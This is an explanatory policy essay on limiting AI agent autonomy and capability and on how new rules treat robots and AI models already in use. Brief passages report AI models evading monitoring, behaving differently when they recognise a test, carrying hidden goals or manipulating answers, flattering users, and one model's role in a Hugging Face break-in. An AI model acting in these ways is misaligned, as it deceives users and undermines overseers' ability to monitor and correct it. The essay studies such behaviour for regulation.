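Researchers have proposed several designs of this kind. To compare them, suppose a factory wants an AI agent to order spare parts and pay suppliers. The agent might order the wrong part, spend too much or send money to a fraudster.

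### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels, according to the role that each leaves for its user.

| Level | User's role | How the factory buys its parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee plans the purchase, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the work, and the employee can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences, and the employee can pause it or request changes |
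| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the employee can only read a log or press an emergency off-switch |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, so a regulator could restrict autonomy without asking anyone to build a less capable model. The regulator might allow level 4 for machine parts but only level 2 for hospital drugs.

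Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to enforce such limits. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues only that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

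The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's technical setup or its environment. Giving the purchasing agent access to a new payment system would therefore require a renewal, although the issuer could review minor changes more quickly.

The proposed test measures how much help an agent needs. The tester first runs the agent alone. If it scores below a pass mark, the tester runs it again with simple approvals, then with advice, and so on until it passes. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 70% of orders correctly alone and 95% with approvals. It is level 5 if the pass mark is 60%, but level 4 if the pass mark is 90%. It is also hard to tell from the test whether an agent stops because its developer made it consult people or because it is bad at the job. A certificate based on this test would therefore partly measure capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate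 from autonomy.

A regulator could run a narrower test today by giving the agent 3,000 opportunities to make a payment without the required approval. If the agent never took one, the 3/n rule would put the violation rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided the agent didn't recognise the test. A payment system that rejects every unapproved request would be stronger evidence that such payments can't happen, because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

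Developers could also meet a level's definition without serving its purpose. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so a level 2 agent might collaborate closely with a second agent while no person takes part. A law that used these levels would have to specify when the user must be human.

Even requiring a human to approve an agent's actions may add little safety. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will start to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions, and leave it to the companies using the system to prevent this through training and procedures. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 payments a day, one of which is fraudulent. An employee who catches 90% of frauds lets one through every ten days. If the employee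 grows bored and catches only 10%, nine get through in the same period, but the agent keeps the same certificate. An inspector could detect this by planting fake frauds among the requests and counting how many the employee stops.

### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure what goes on inside the model as well. They divide agency into three properties:

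- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how hard it keeps trying after a setback.

Their method uses linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from the numbers inside a neural network. To build one for persistence, researchers would record those numbers while the model worked through scenarios that show different degrees of persistence. They would then look for a direction, or pattern of differences, that separates the more persistent cases from the less persistent ones. To change the property, software would add a multiple of such a direction while the model ran:

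new internal state = old internal state + α × direction

A negative α should make the model less persistent. The software would adjust α until the reading from a second probe reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph compare the result to a volume dial. A regulator could set different limits by field, so that an agent in critical infrastructure had little independence but enough persistence to be reliable. Boddy and Joseph also suggest compulsory tests before release, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and an absolute ceiling for every field.

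Internal readings may be harder to fake than good behaviour in front of testers. But the method is still a hypothesis. Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph propose extending this to agency, and say their approach still needs validation across different fields and types of agent. Until someone shows that a reading of 0.3 predicts less dangerous behaviour than a reading of 0.6, a regulator can't choose a sensible limit, and an insurer can't base premiums on one.

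Much of an agent's persistence may also come from software outside the model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task and then gives up. If a simple program restarts it until it has made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The probe could measure the same low persistence on every attempt, so a regulator would have to test the whole agent as well as the model.

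### Aguirre's case against combining three abilities

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, matches experts but does only one kind of task. Aguirre would let companies build systems like these and reserve the strictest rules for systems with all three properties.

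The appendices to his essay, published as Keep The Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, turn this idea into a system of approvals.

| Type of AI | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the use, and may include an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
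| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The fourth row would probably cover products that companies already sell. Aguirre classed OpenAI's older GPT-4 as general but not strongly autonomous or intelligent. Today's leading models carry out long tasks with little supervision and match experts in many subjects, so their developers would need an approval that no current law requires.

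The computing caps are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A group of chips working at the speed cap would reach the training cap in about 116 days. Aguirre's accounting rules make the training cap harder to avoid. For example, if a large model generates the training data for a small one, the computation used to train the large model counts towards the small one's total.

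A cap on computing power is easy to state and relatively easy to check, but better training methods weaken it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, then after three years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what once took about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, but the agency would first have to notice the improvement and persuade governments to act.

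He also proposes a liability scheme that legislators could introduce before regulators write detailed standards. Developers and operators of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct and, in the worst cases, face criminal penalties.

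A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it used much less computing power than the caps allow. This gives developers a financial reason to choose a safer design without a regulator specifying one. If the factory's supplier sold a system that could only compare spare parts, the supplier would have a good claim that the system was narrow.

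The incentive weakens for the largest disasters. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A company with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $200 million instead of $1 billion. Joint liability helps if a richer company is also responsible, and personal penalties give executives something else to lose. Aguirre himself considers liability the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm and wants regulation to do that instead.

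Regulators can already estimate computing power and compare a model with human experts. Deciding whether a system is passive is harder, because Aguirre's definition covers what the system could do after modest modification. Showing a guaranteed limit on risk is harder still, because there is no accepted way to do it for a general-purpose agent.

### An AI that explains but does not act

Boddy and Joseph present their limits as a step towards the aims of a more radical proposal, the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

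The design has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other part uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system doesn't have to rely on a single theory.

At the factory, an employee could ask such a system whether a new supplier is fraudulent. Suppose it gives 70% weight to a theory under which the chance of fraud is 1%, and 30% weight to another under which it is 20%. The overall estimate is:

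(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 6.7%

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would answer 1% and, with a cutoff of 5%, would let the payment through, while the more cautious system would stop it. Bengio's group also suggests using Scientist AI this way as a guardrail to check actions proposed by a less trustworthy agent.

A tester would need to know whether the probabilities are accurate. If the system gives each of 1,000 suppliers a 5% chance of fraud, about 50 should turn out to be fraudulent. This check works for common events but not for an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count. The tester would also have to show that the system has no hidden goals and doesn't choose its answers to influence people. Existing tests can find evidence of these problems but can't rule them out. The 2025 paper set out a research plan, so regulators had no finished system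 to approve.

### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, set out in 2024 by a group that included Bengio and the researcher David Dalrymple, aims to provide both. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
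- A **specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The condition in the last part is important. If ε is the highest risk that the proof allows and q is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, then:

true risk ≤ ε + q

A proof might limit the risk to one in a million, but if there is a 1% chance that the world model is seriously wrong, the overall guarantee can only limit the risk to about 1%. A better proof wouldn't help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the world model.

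The proofs used to be a major obstacle. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

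The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for faults by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs (fuzzing). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the test programs' starting points. They address whether each compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

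The proofs cover far more inputs than testing could. They apply to inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹³ of them, a number with only 14 digits. The proofs assume that the processor and operating system behave like the mathematical models Claude used, and they don't cover other ways of running the libraries.

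Proofs have become easier to produce, which makes it more realistic to require verified software around an AI model, such as the code for its off-switch or its spending limit. The factory could ask for a proof that the payment software, acting as a runtime guard, never sends more than $10,000 without a signed approval, regardless of the AI model's output.

But the agent could still send a fraudster ten payments of $9,000. The factory could fix this by limiting the daily total, but it would then need a rule about fraud, and no line of code can define whether the person behind a bank account is honest. "The program doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every library, but someone has to describe the facts about people, laws and machines that determine whether an agent behaves safely.

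People who work on verification make the same point about ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if customers believe this, but the payment example suggests the claim is right. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

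Regulators can already ask for proofs about small, well-defined pieces of software. Proofs about the large neural network inside an agent are much harder, and proving that an agent will act safely in the open world would need a world model that nobody has built.

### Turning a tool into an agent

Limits on autonomy have an obvious loophole. A programmer can write a short loop that asks a question-answering model what to do next, carries out the answer and reports the result back. If the factory connected this loop to its bank account, a system sold as a passive adviser would start making payments.

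Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. That closes the loophole, but few powerful general-purpose models would then qualify for lighter rules. To test a supposedly passive model, a regulator could give a skilled team a week to build an agent from it, then measure the longest task the agent could finish. The leading models would almost certainly count as autonomous, since companies already sell agents built on them.

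A developer can watch for signs of such a loop and cut off the customer, but only if the model runs on the developer's servers. It may be more practical to put the limit in the system that the agent uses. For example, a bank could refuse any payment that a person hasn't approved, whichever model requested it. This wouldn't stop a model that could steal a person's credentials, so it would work better against careless users than determined attackers.

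### What less autonomy would cost

Human approval takes time, so requiring it only for actions that are hard to reverse would preserve much more of an agent's value than requiring it for every action. If the purchasing agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each decision takes two minutes, the employee spends more than six and a half hours on approvals, and the factory might as well do without the agent. If the agent asks only about the ten payments that would be hard to reverse, the employee spends 20 minutes.

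Sometimes human involvement makes the result worse. Feng and colleagues give the example of information too complex for the user to understand. They also see a case for level 5 agents in closed environments where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

The software proofs are a good example of both. According to Keles, Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for the project. A person who read one line a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to review them. No one has to do this, because a separate and much simpler program can check every step of a proof. Autonomy did little harm here because a machine could check the result before anyone relied on it. The law could reasonably allow more autonomy for such tasks than for paying bills, where a mistake may be noticed only after the money has gone.

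Aguirre argues that people can get nearly all the benefits of AI from tools that leave humans in charge. He would give biologists better software instead of replacing them with digital scientists. He admits that this would delay cures for diseases and calls the delay a real loss. He replies that people who wait can still have the benefits later, while a catastrophe could be permanent. This is persuasive if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but people who die during the delay from diseases that AI could have helped cure would never get those benefits. He does not measure the lost benefits or the reduced risk, so a legislator would have to judge both.

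### What if rivals don't follow?

A country that restricts autonomy might lose business or military advantage to one that doesn't. This concern is weaker for limits on particular uses. If a country required human approval for large payments, foreign AI agents operating there would have to meet the same rule as domestic ones, so its developers would not be at a disadvantage in its market. The country could still lose some productivity relative to countries with looser rules.

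The objection is much stronger against limits on development, because a company or government elsewhere could train the prohibited model. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would therefore start by asking companies to pause training runs above the cap. It would then negotiate with other countries, warning that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the agreement.

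The plan relies on chips to detect cheating. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. The method could help enforce a cap on computing, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on autonomy, because the same chips can run the same model as either an adviser or an agent.

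### Limiting capability instead

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on this limit. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in intelligence.

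The limits could depend partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the pieces that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words in a text. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better prediction lowers the perplexity. A rule might forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity on an agreed set of texts until they had demonstrated stronger safeguards.

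The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because developers can keep raising an "evolving" limit. Whether the proposal would restrain them depends on who decides that the safeguards are sufficient, and on whether that person can refuse approval.

One weakness of the measure is that a developer could make its model appear to stay within the limit by training it to predict the agreed texts badly while keeping its other abilities.

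Perplexity also doesn't measure some of the abilities that matter most for autonomy. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at completing long tasks, and this can improve an agent without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its agents more capable. Reed and colleagues also fear that reinforcement learning may teach agents to get around monitoring. A limit on perplexity alone could encourage the kind of system that limits on autonomy are meant to prevent.

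A limit on autonomy would let the factory use a very capable model as long as a person approves the payments, but it would give little protection if someone stole the model and removed the approval step. A limit on capability would still protect people in that case, because the dangerous model wouldn't exist. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. But nobody could use the more capable model, even as an adviser.

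Regulators can limit autonomy sooner than capability, because they can already test whether a payment system blocks unapproved transfers and whether the people who approve transfers notice planted frauds. They could begin with uses where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. Before limiting capability, they would need a better measure than perplexity alone, probably one that combines text prediction with tests of long tasks. They would also need an outside body with the power to decide that a developer isn't ready for the next step.

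## What happens to robots and models already in use when the rules change?

When lawmakers write new safety rules for robots or AI models, they also have to decide what to do about the ones people already use. They have five main choices:

- exempt old systems for good
- exempt them until someone modifies them
- require retrofits, which add the new protection to old systems
- set a phase-out date, after which nobody may use an old system that doesn't comply
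- withdraw them at once

Both kinds of exemption are forms of grandfathering. They protect money that owners have already spent, but they can also keep less safe machines in use for longer.

### How quickly does a fleet change?

Suppose a country's warehouse robots each last 12 years and their ages are evenly spread. A new law requires better protection, but only on new robots. Each year one-twelfth of the fleet wears out, and the owners buy replacements that comply. After five years, 5/12 of the fleet, or 42%, complies. The owners retire the last old robot after 12 years.

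If the fleet also grows by 10% a year, the complying share after t years is:

share = 1 − (1 − t/12) / 1.1ᵗ

After five years, this gives about 64%. The improvement is partly misleading, because 583 old robots are still at work in both cases and the growing fleet just has more new ones. If the fleet had already been growing by 10% a year before the law, its robots would have been younger at the start, so about 714 old robots would remain and only 56% of the fleet would comply.

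The exemption can slow the change further if the new protection makes replacements more expensive, because owners then have a reason to repair their old robots instead. If they keep each robot for 15 years, they will retire none in the first three years.

| Fleet | Complying after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant size, old robots last 12 years | 42% | 83% |
| Grows 10% a year, old robots last 12 years | 64% | 94% |
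| Constant size, old robots last 15 years | 17% | 58% |
| Grows 10% a year, old robots last 15 years | 48% | 84% |

Suppose each robot runs for 6,000 hours a year, the old design injures someone once every 100,000 hours, and the new design injures people one-fifth as often. Keeping 1,000 old robots in use for three extra years would mean 18 million more hours of operation and about 180 injuries. New robots would cause about 36 injuries over the same number of hours.

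### Comparing the five choices

The table applies each choice to the constant fleet of 1,000 robots. It counts only injuries that old robots cause before they are retrofitted or retired.

| Choice | Injuries from old robots | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt for good | 360, or 540 if owners keep them for 15 years | Rewards owners for keeping old robots |
| Exempt until modified | Up to the same numbers | Discourages useful improvements |
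| Retrofit evenly over two years | About 57 | Some old designs can't take the new protection |
| Phase out after five years | About 240 | Owners may all wait until the last moment |
| Withdraw at once | 0 | Work stops, or people do dangerous jobs by hand |

An exemption that ends when the owner modifies the system can discourage safety improvements. If better brakes cost $2,000 but fitting them means spending another $20,000 to meet other requirements, many owners will keep the old brakes. The law could avoid this by letting owners make listed safety improvements without losing the exemption.

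Retrofits prevent more injuries than any option except immediate withdrawal, but their value depends on how long each robot will stay in use. A $20,000 retrofit on a robot with ten years left prevents about half an injury, which works out to roughly $42,000 per injury prevented. On a robot with one year left, the same retrofit costs about $417,000 per injury prevented. A regulator could therefore require retrofits on newer robots and set a firm retirement date for the oldest.

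A single phase-out date creates a supply problem. If owners replace robots only when they wear out, 583 will still need replacing on the final day of a five-year phase-out. Makers normally supply this fleet with about 83 replacements a year, so they would face seven years' demand at once. Staggered dates would spread out the orders.

### Who should bear the cost of a new rule?

The usual case for exemptions is that changing the rules after owners have bought their equipment is unfair and discourages investment. The economist and lawyer Kaplow (1986) challenges this in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, arguing that the risk of a new law is much like other business risks. A warehouse that buys a robot also takes the risk that a rival will introduce a better one, and the government doesn't compensate it if that happens.

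Exemptions also remove a reason to plan ahead. Suppose a company can buy an ordinary robot for $100,000 or a safer one for $110,000, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the law will soon require a $50,000 retrofit on the ordinary one. If it expects no exemption, the ordinary robot has an expected cost of $115,000, so the company buys the safer one. If it expects an exemption, it saves $10,000 by buying the ordinary robot. A company that can't bear the risk of a retrofit could buy insurance, or lease its robots from a firm with a larger and more varied stock.

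Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) adds that appeals to owners' expectations are circular, because owners can expect an exemption only if governments usually grant one. It also points out that new laws create gains as well as losses. A maker that invested early in a safer robot gains when the law requires that design, and exempting its competitors' customers takes away part of that gain.

The argument depends on companies being able to foresee the change and insure against it. A small warehouse may have had no way to know that a learned controller would turn out to have a particular fault. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, notes that insurance markets can fail and that governments sometimes make bad rules. Refusing all relief may also delay good rules, presumably because owners who stand to lose will fight them harder. Kaplow later attributed some of his 1986 statements to "excessive exuberance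 or carelessness".

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) gives a different reason for some exemptions. An owner who obeyed the old rule has already achieved part of the new rule's benefit, so the rest may not justify the cost of adapting. For example, suppose an old type of scanner costs $3,500 a year and reduces the expected harm from a robot to $3,000 a year. A new type costs $4,000 a year and reduces the harm to $2,000. For a new robot, the new scanner is better because its cost and the remaining harm total $6,000 a year, compared with $6,500 for the old scanner. But an owner who has already paid for the old scanner would spend another $4,000 a year to prevent only $1,000 of harm. In this case, the law should require the new scanner on new robots and exempt robots that already have the old one.

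Shavell's reasoning supports exempting an older Digit that works behind barriers, at least while it stays there. The case for exempting a robot with little protection is much weaker, because applying the new rule to it would prevent far more harm.

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that retrofitting can be expensive but argue that exemptions for old equipment need significant limits. An exemption gives old equipment an advantage over new equipment, which grows if owners can modernise the old equipment without meeting the new standard. They find that unlimited exemptions create bad incentives and aren't justified by fairness. A robot's owner may fairly ask for time to recover an investment, but that is a weak reason to exempt the robot long after it has paid for itself.

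### Europe's cut-off dates

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must follow the old Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 and the Regulation from the next day. The farm machinery association CEMA points out that there is no period in which they can choose between the two. But they have had about three and a half years to prepare, and a maker whose robot already meets both laws can cite both in its declaration of conformity.

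EU law (European Parliament and Council, 2023) lets dealers keep selling machines that makers lawfully placed on the market before the new rules start to apply. EU product law normally applies this test to each unit. A robot that its maker supplied to a dealer before that date can still be sold in February 2027 under the old rules, but an identical robot that first leaves the factory that month must meet the new ones. Certificates that outside bodies issued under the old Directive stay valid until they expire.

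A robot already in use can stay in use under the old design rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Authorities can still apply the Regulation's enforcement procedures to older machines that are dangerous. A separate EU directive on work equipment also requires employers to make sure the machines their staff use stay safe.

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. Industry groups also asked to postpone outside assessment of machine-learning safety systems until at least 24 months after official guidance was ready. The trade union confederation ETUC strongly opposed both requests. A delay would give engineers clearer tests to work with, but every robot sold before the requirements applied could stay in use for a decade.

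The AI Act is more lenient toward existing high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the maker lawfully sold or put into service at least one before the deadline. A company that sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, if the design doesn't change. The fleet calculation doesn't work here, because new sales can add to the stock of exempt systems. The rule also gives the company a reason not to redesign the system, even if a new design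 would be safer.

Lawmakers made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A similar deadline for private companies would have limited the incentive to keep selling old designs.

Other parts of the Act give existing systems much less time. Companies whose AI systems generated text, images, audio or video before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December, in effect four months, to make the output identifiable as artificial. The Commission had proposed six months and the Parliament three, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Act's prohibitions apply to old systems as well as new ones. Since 2 December they have included a ban on systems intended to create sexual deepfakes of real people without consent.

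General-purpose models have a separate deadline under Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines don't require these developers to retrain a model where they can't undo past steps, but the developers must disclose and justify the gaps. This compromise is reasonable for missing records about training data, but it would be a poor one for a dangerous ability that the developer could still control with a guard.

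Most robots count as machinery, so they fall outside these provisions. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The wording of those requirements will determine whether robot makers can keep selling existing models unchanged.

### America's restriction on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. The restriction follows a decision by national security officials, who fear that attackers could take control of the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

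The restriction exempts previously authorised models, so companies can still import and sell them and owners can keep using theirs (FCC, 2026). It also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. The maker of a new model can apply to the Department of War for a "Conditional Approval", which the FCC's public notice describes as a finding that the device doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), a robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the test for a domestic product under the Buy American rules, which depends on where the product and its components are made. The term therefore covers robots that American companies build abroad, not only Chinese brands.

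The exemption prevents sudden losses for importers and customers, but it fits poorly with the security argument, because attackers who could take over a new foreign robot might also be able to take over an older one of similar design. The restriction could even keep the worse design on sale. Suppose a foreign maker improves its humanoid's encryption and the way the robot falls. If the FCC treats the improved robot as a new model, the maker needs a Conditional Approval to sell it in the United States but can keep selling the old one there.

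The FCC has partly addressed this problem by temporarily waiving some limits on changes to authorised devices. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that makers can provide security updates for existing robots until 2029. Without that waiver, the exemption could have left known security faults unfixed in robots already in use.

The exemption may not last, so robot importers would be unwise to assume that they can sell today's models indefinitely. An October 2025 order created a process for banning further imports and sales of equipment that the FCC had already authorised, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the FCC has since proposed such a ban for certain "military-grade" foreign drones.

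### Old power plants without an end date

The US Clean Air Act shows what can happen when an exemption has no end date. The 1970 Act and its 1977 amendments required new power plants to install expensive pollution controls but generally exempted existing ones. Hsu (2006) explains that Congress wanted to avoid disrupting owners' plans and discouraging investment. Installing the controls during construction also seemed cheaper than adding them later.

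Lawmakers expected the exemption to matter for only a limited time. But Flatt and Connolly's *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control* describes how some companies extended the lives of old plants through work they classed as minor repairs, which didn't trigger the new requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency spent decades working out which changes should trigger them, and in 2002 the Bush administration began to exempt more changes. Nash and Revesz acknowledge that this encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged improvements that owners would otherwise have made.

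By the mid-2000s, only about a quarter of power plants had fully updated their pollution controls, according to Potts (2007). More than 60% were exempt from many of the Act's requirements. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) found in *Still your grandfather's boiler* that even 30 years after the law passed, the exemption raised a coal boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points. It also added about 800 hours to the boiler's annual operation, or about 9% of the hours in a year.

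The effect of a 1.5-point difference in annual retirement rates grows over time. If 3.5% of boilers without an exemption retire each year, 49% are left after 20 years. If 2% of exempt boilers retire each year, 67% are left.

Bialek and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide alone caused up to $65 billion in damage a year. They call this a rough calculation, and it depends heavily on the value they give to better health. For robot regulators, the stronger evidence is that owners kept exempt equipment longer and used it more.

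Once the exemption existed, it was hard to remove. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have required old plants to meet the standards for new ones within ten years, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced another bill to end the exemption, but Congress passed neither. Huber (2011) calls the treatment of coal plants the most notorious example of excessive relief in environmental policy.

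### Single-hulled oil tankers

Oil tankers are a better example of a phase-out. A single-hulled tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea, while a double-hulled tanker has two, with a gap between them. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It required double hulls on new tankers and set retirement dates for older ones, ranging from 1995 to 2015 depending on their age, size and design.

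The UN's International Maritime Organization adopted similar rules in 1992, which let many older ships operate until they were 25 or 30 years old. The *Erika* broke up off France in 1999, and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002. After each disaster, governments brought the retirement dates forward, and most single-hulled tankers had to leave international trade by 2010. Some countries allowed certain ships to continue until 2015.

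The original schedule was too slow to prevent the *Prestige* disaster. The ship, which was 26 years old and could legally have kept sailing until 2005, spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil.

The later dates held for practical reasons. Shipyards already knew how to build double hulls, and staggered retirements gave them time to supply replacements. Port inspectors could easily tell what kind of hull a ship had, and a port could turn away ships that didn't comply, so an owner who missed the deadline lost business immediately.

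The US National Research Council estimated in 1998 that a double hull added 9–17% to the cost of building a tanker. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of spills in tanker accidents by 62%. Large spills worldwide also fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two in the 2010s, but much of that drop came before double hulls were common, and better navigation and stricter inspections probably contributed. In an earlier analysis, Scott Brown and Ian Savage concluded that the spills avoided in American waters were worth less than the hulls cost. The phase-out is an example of how to enforce a deadline, but it is less certain that this one was worth the money.

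### Automatic braking for American trains

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month, Congress required the technology by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

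Most railways were going to miss the deadline. They couldn't buy a finished system that worked across the national network, and each railway's locomotives had to communicate with equipment on other companies' tracks. The railways also needed radio frequencies and thousands of antenna poles. In 2013 the FCC told them to stop putting up poles while it worked out how to review the effects on historic and tribal sites.

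Several railways warned that once the deadline arrived, they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on lines without positive train control. Congress then extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. In December 2017 a passenger train in Washington State took a curve too fast and derailed, killing three people. Investigators found that the system would have prevented the accident.

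The railways met the final deadline, and by the end of 2020 the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles that needed it. To qualify for the last extension, a railway had to install all the equipment, obtain the radio frequencies and train its staff by the end of 2018. The Federal Railroad Administration published each railway's progress and could fine those that fell behind.

Freight railways spent more than $10 billion on the system. In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated that it would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits over two decades. A retrofit can therefore work technically and still be an expensive way to save lives.

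Requiring better scanners on wheeled robots would resemble the tanker rules, because the technology exists, an inspector can see whether a robot has it, and a regulator could set retirement dates by age. Requiring every old humanoid to kneel safely would be more like requiring positive train control in 2008. There is no accepted test for kneeling safely, and some robots may not have suitable joints. A regulator could set dates for intermediate steps, such as finishing a test design and a 50-robot trial, and keep the humanoids behind barriers until the retrofit is ready.

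### Withdrawing a hosted AI model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can replace it for every customer within a day. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively and began rolling it back three days later.

Long grace periods make less sense for such models. A robot might last 12 years, but a developer might replace its models every 18 months. In that case, a model released just before 2 August 2025 would be replaced in early 2027, months before it had to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so the grace period would exempt it completely.

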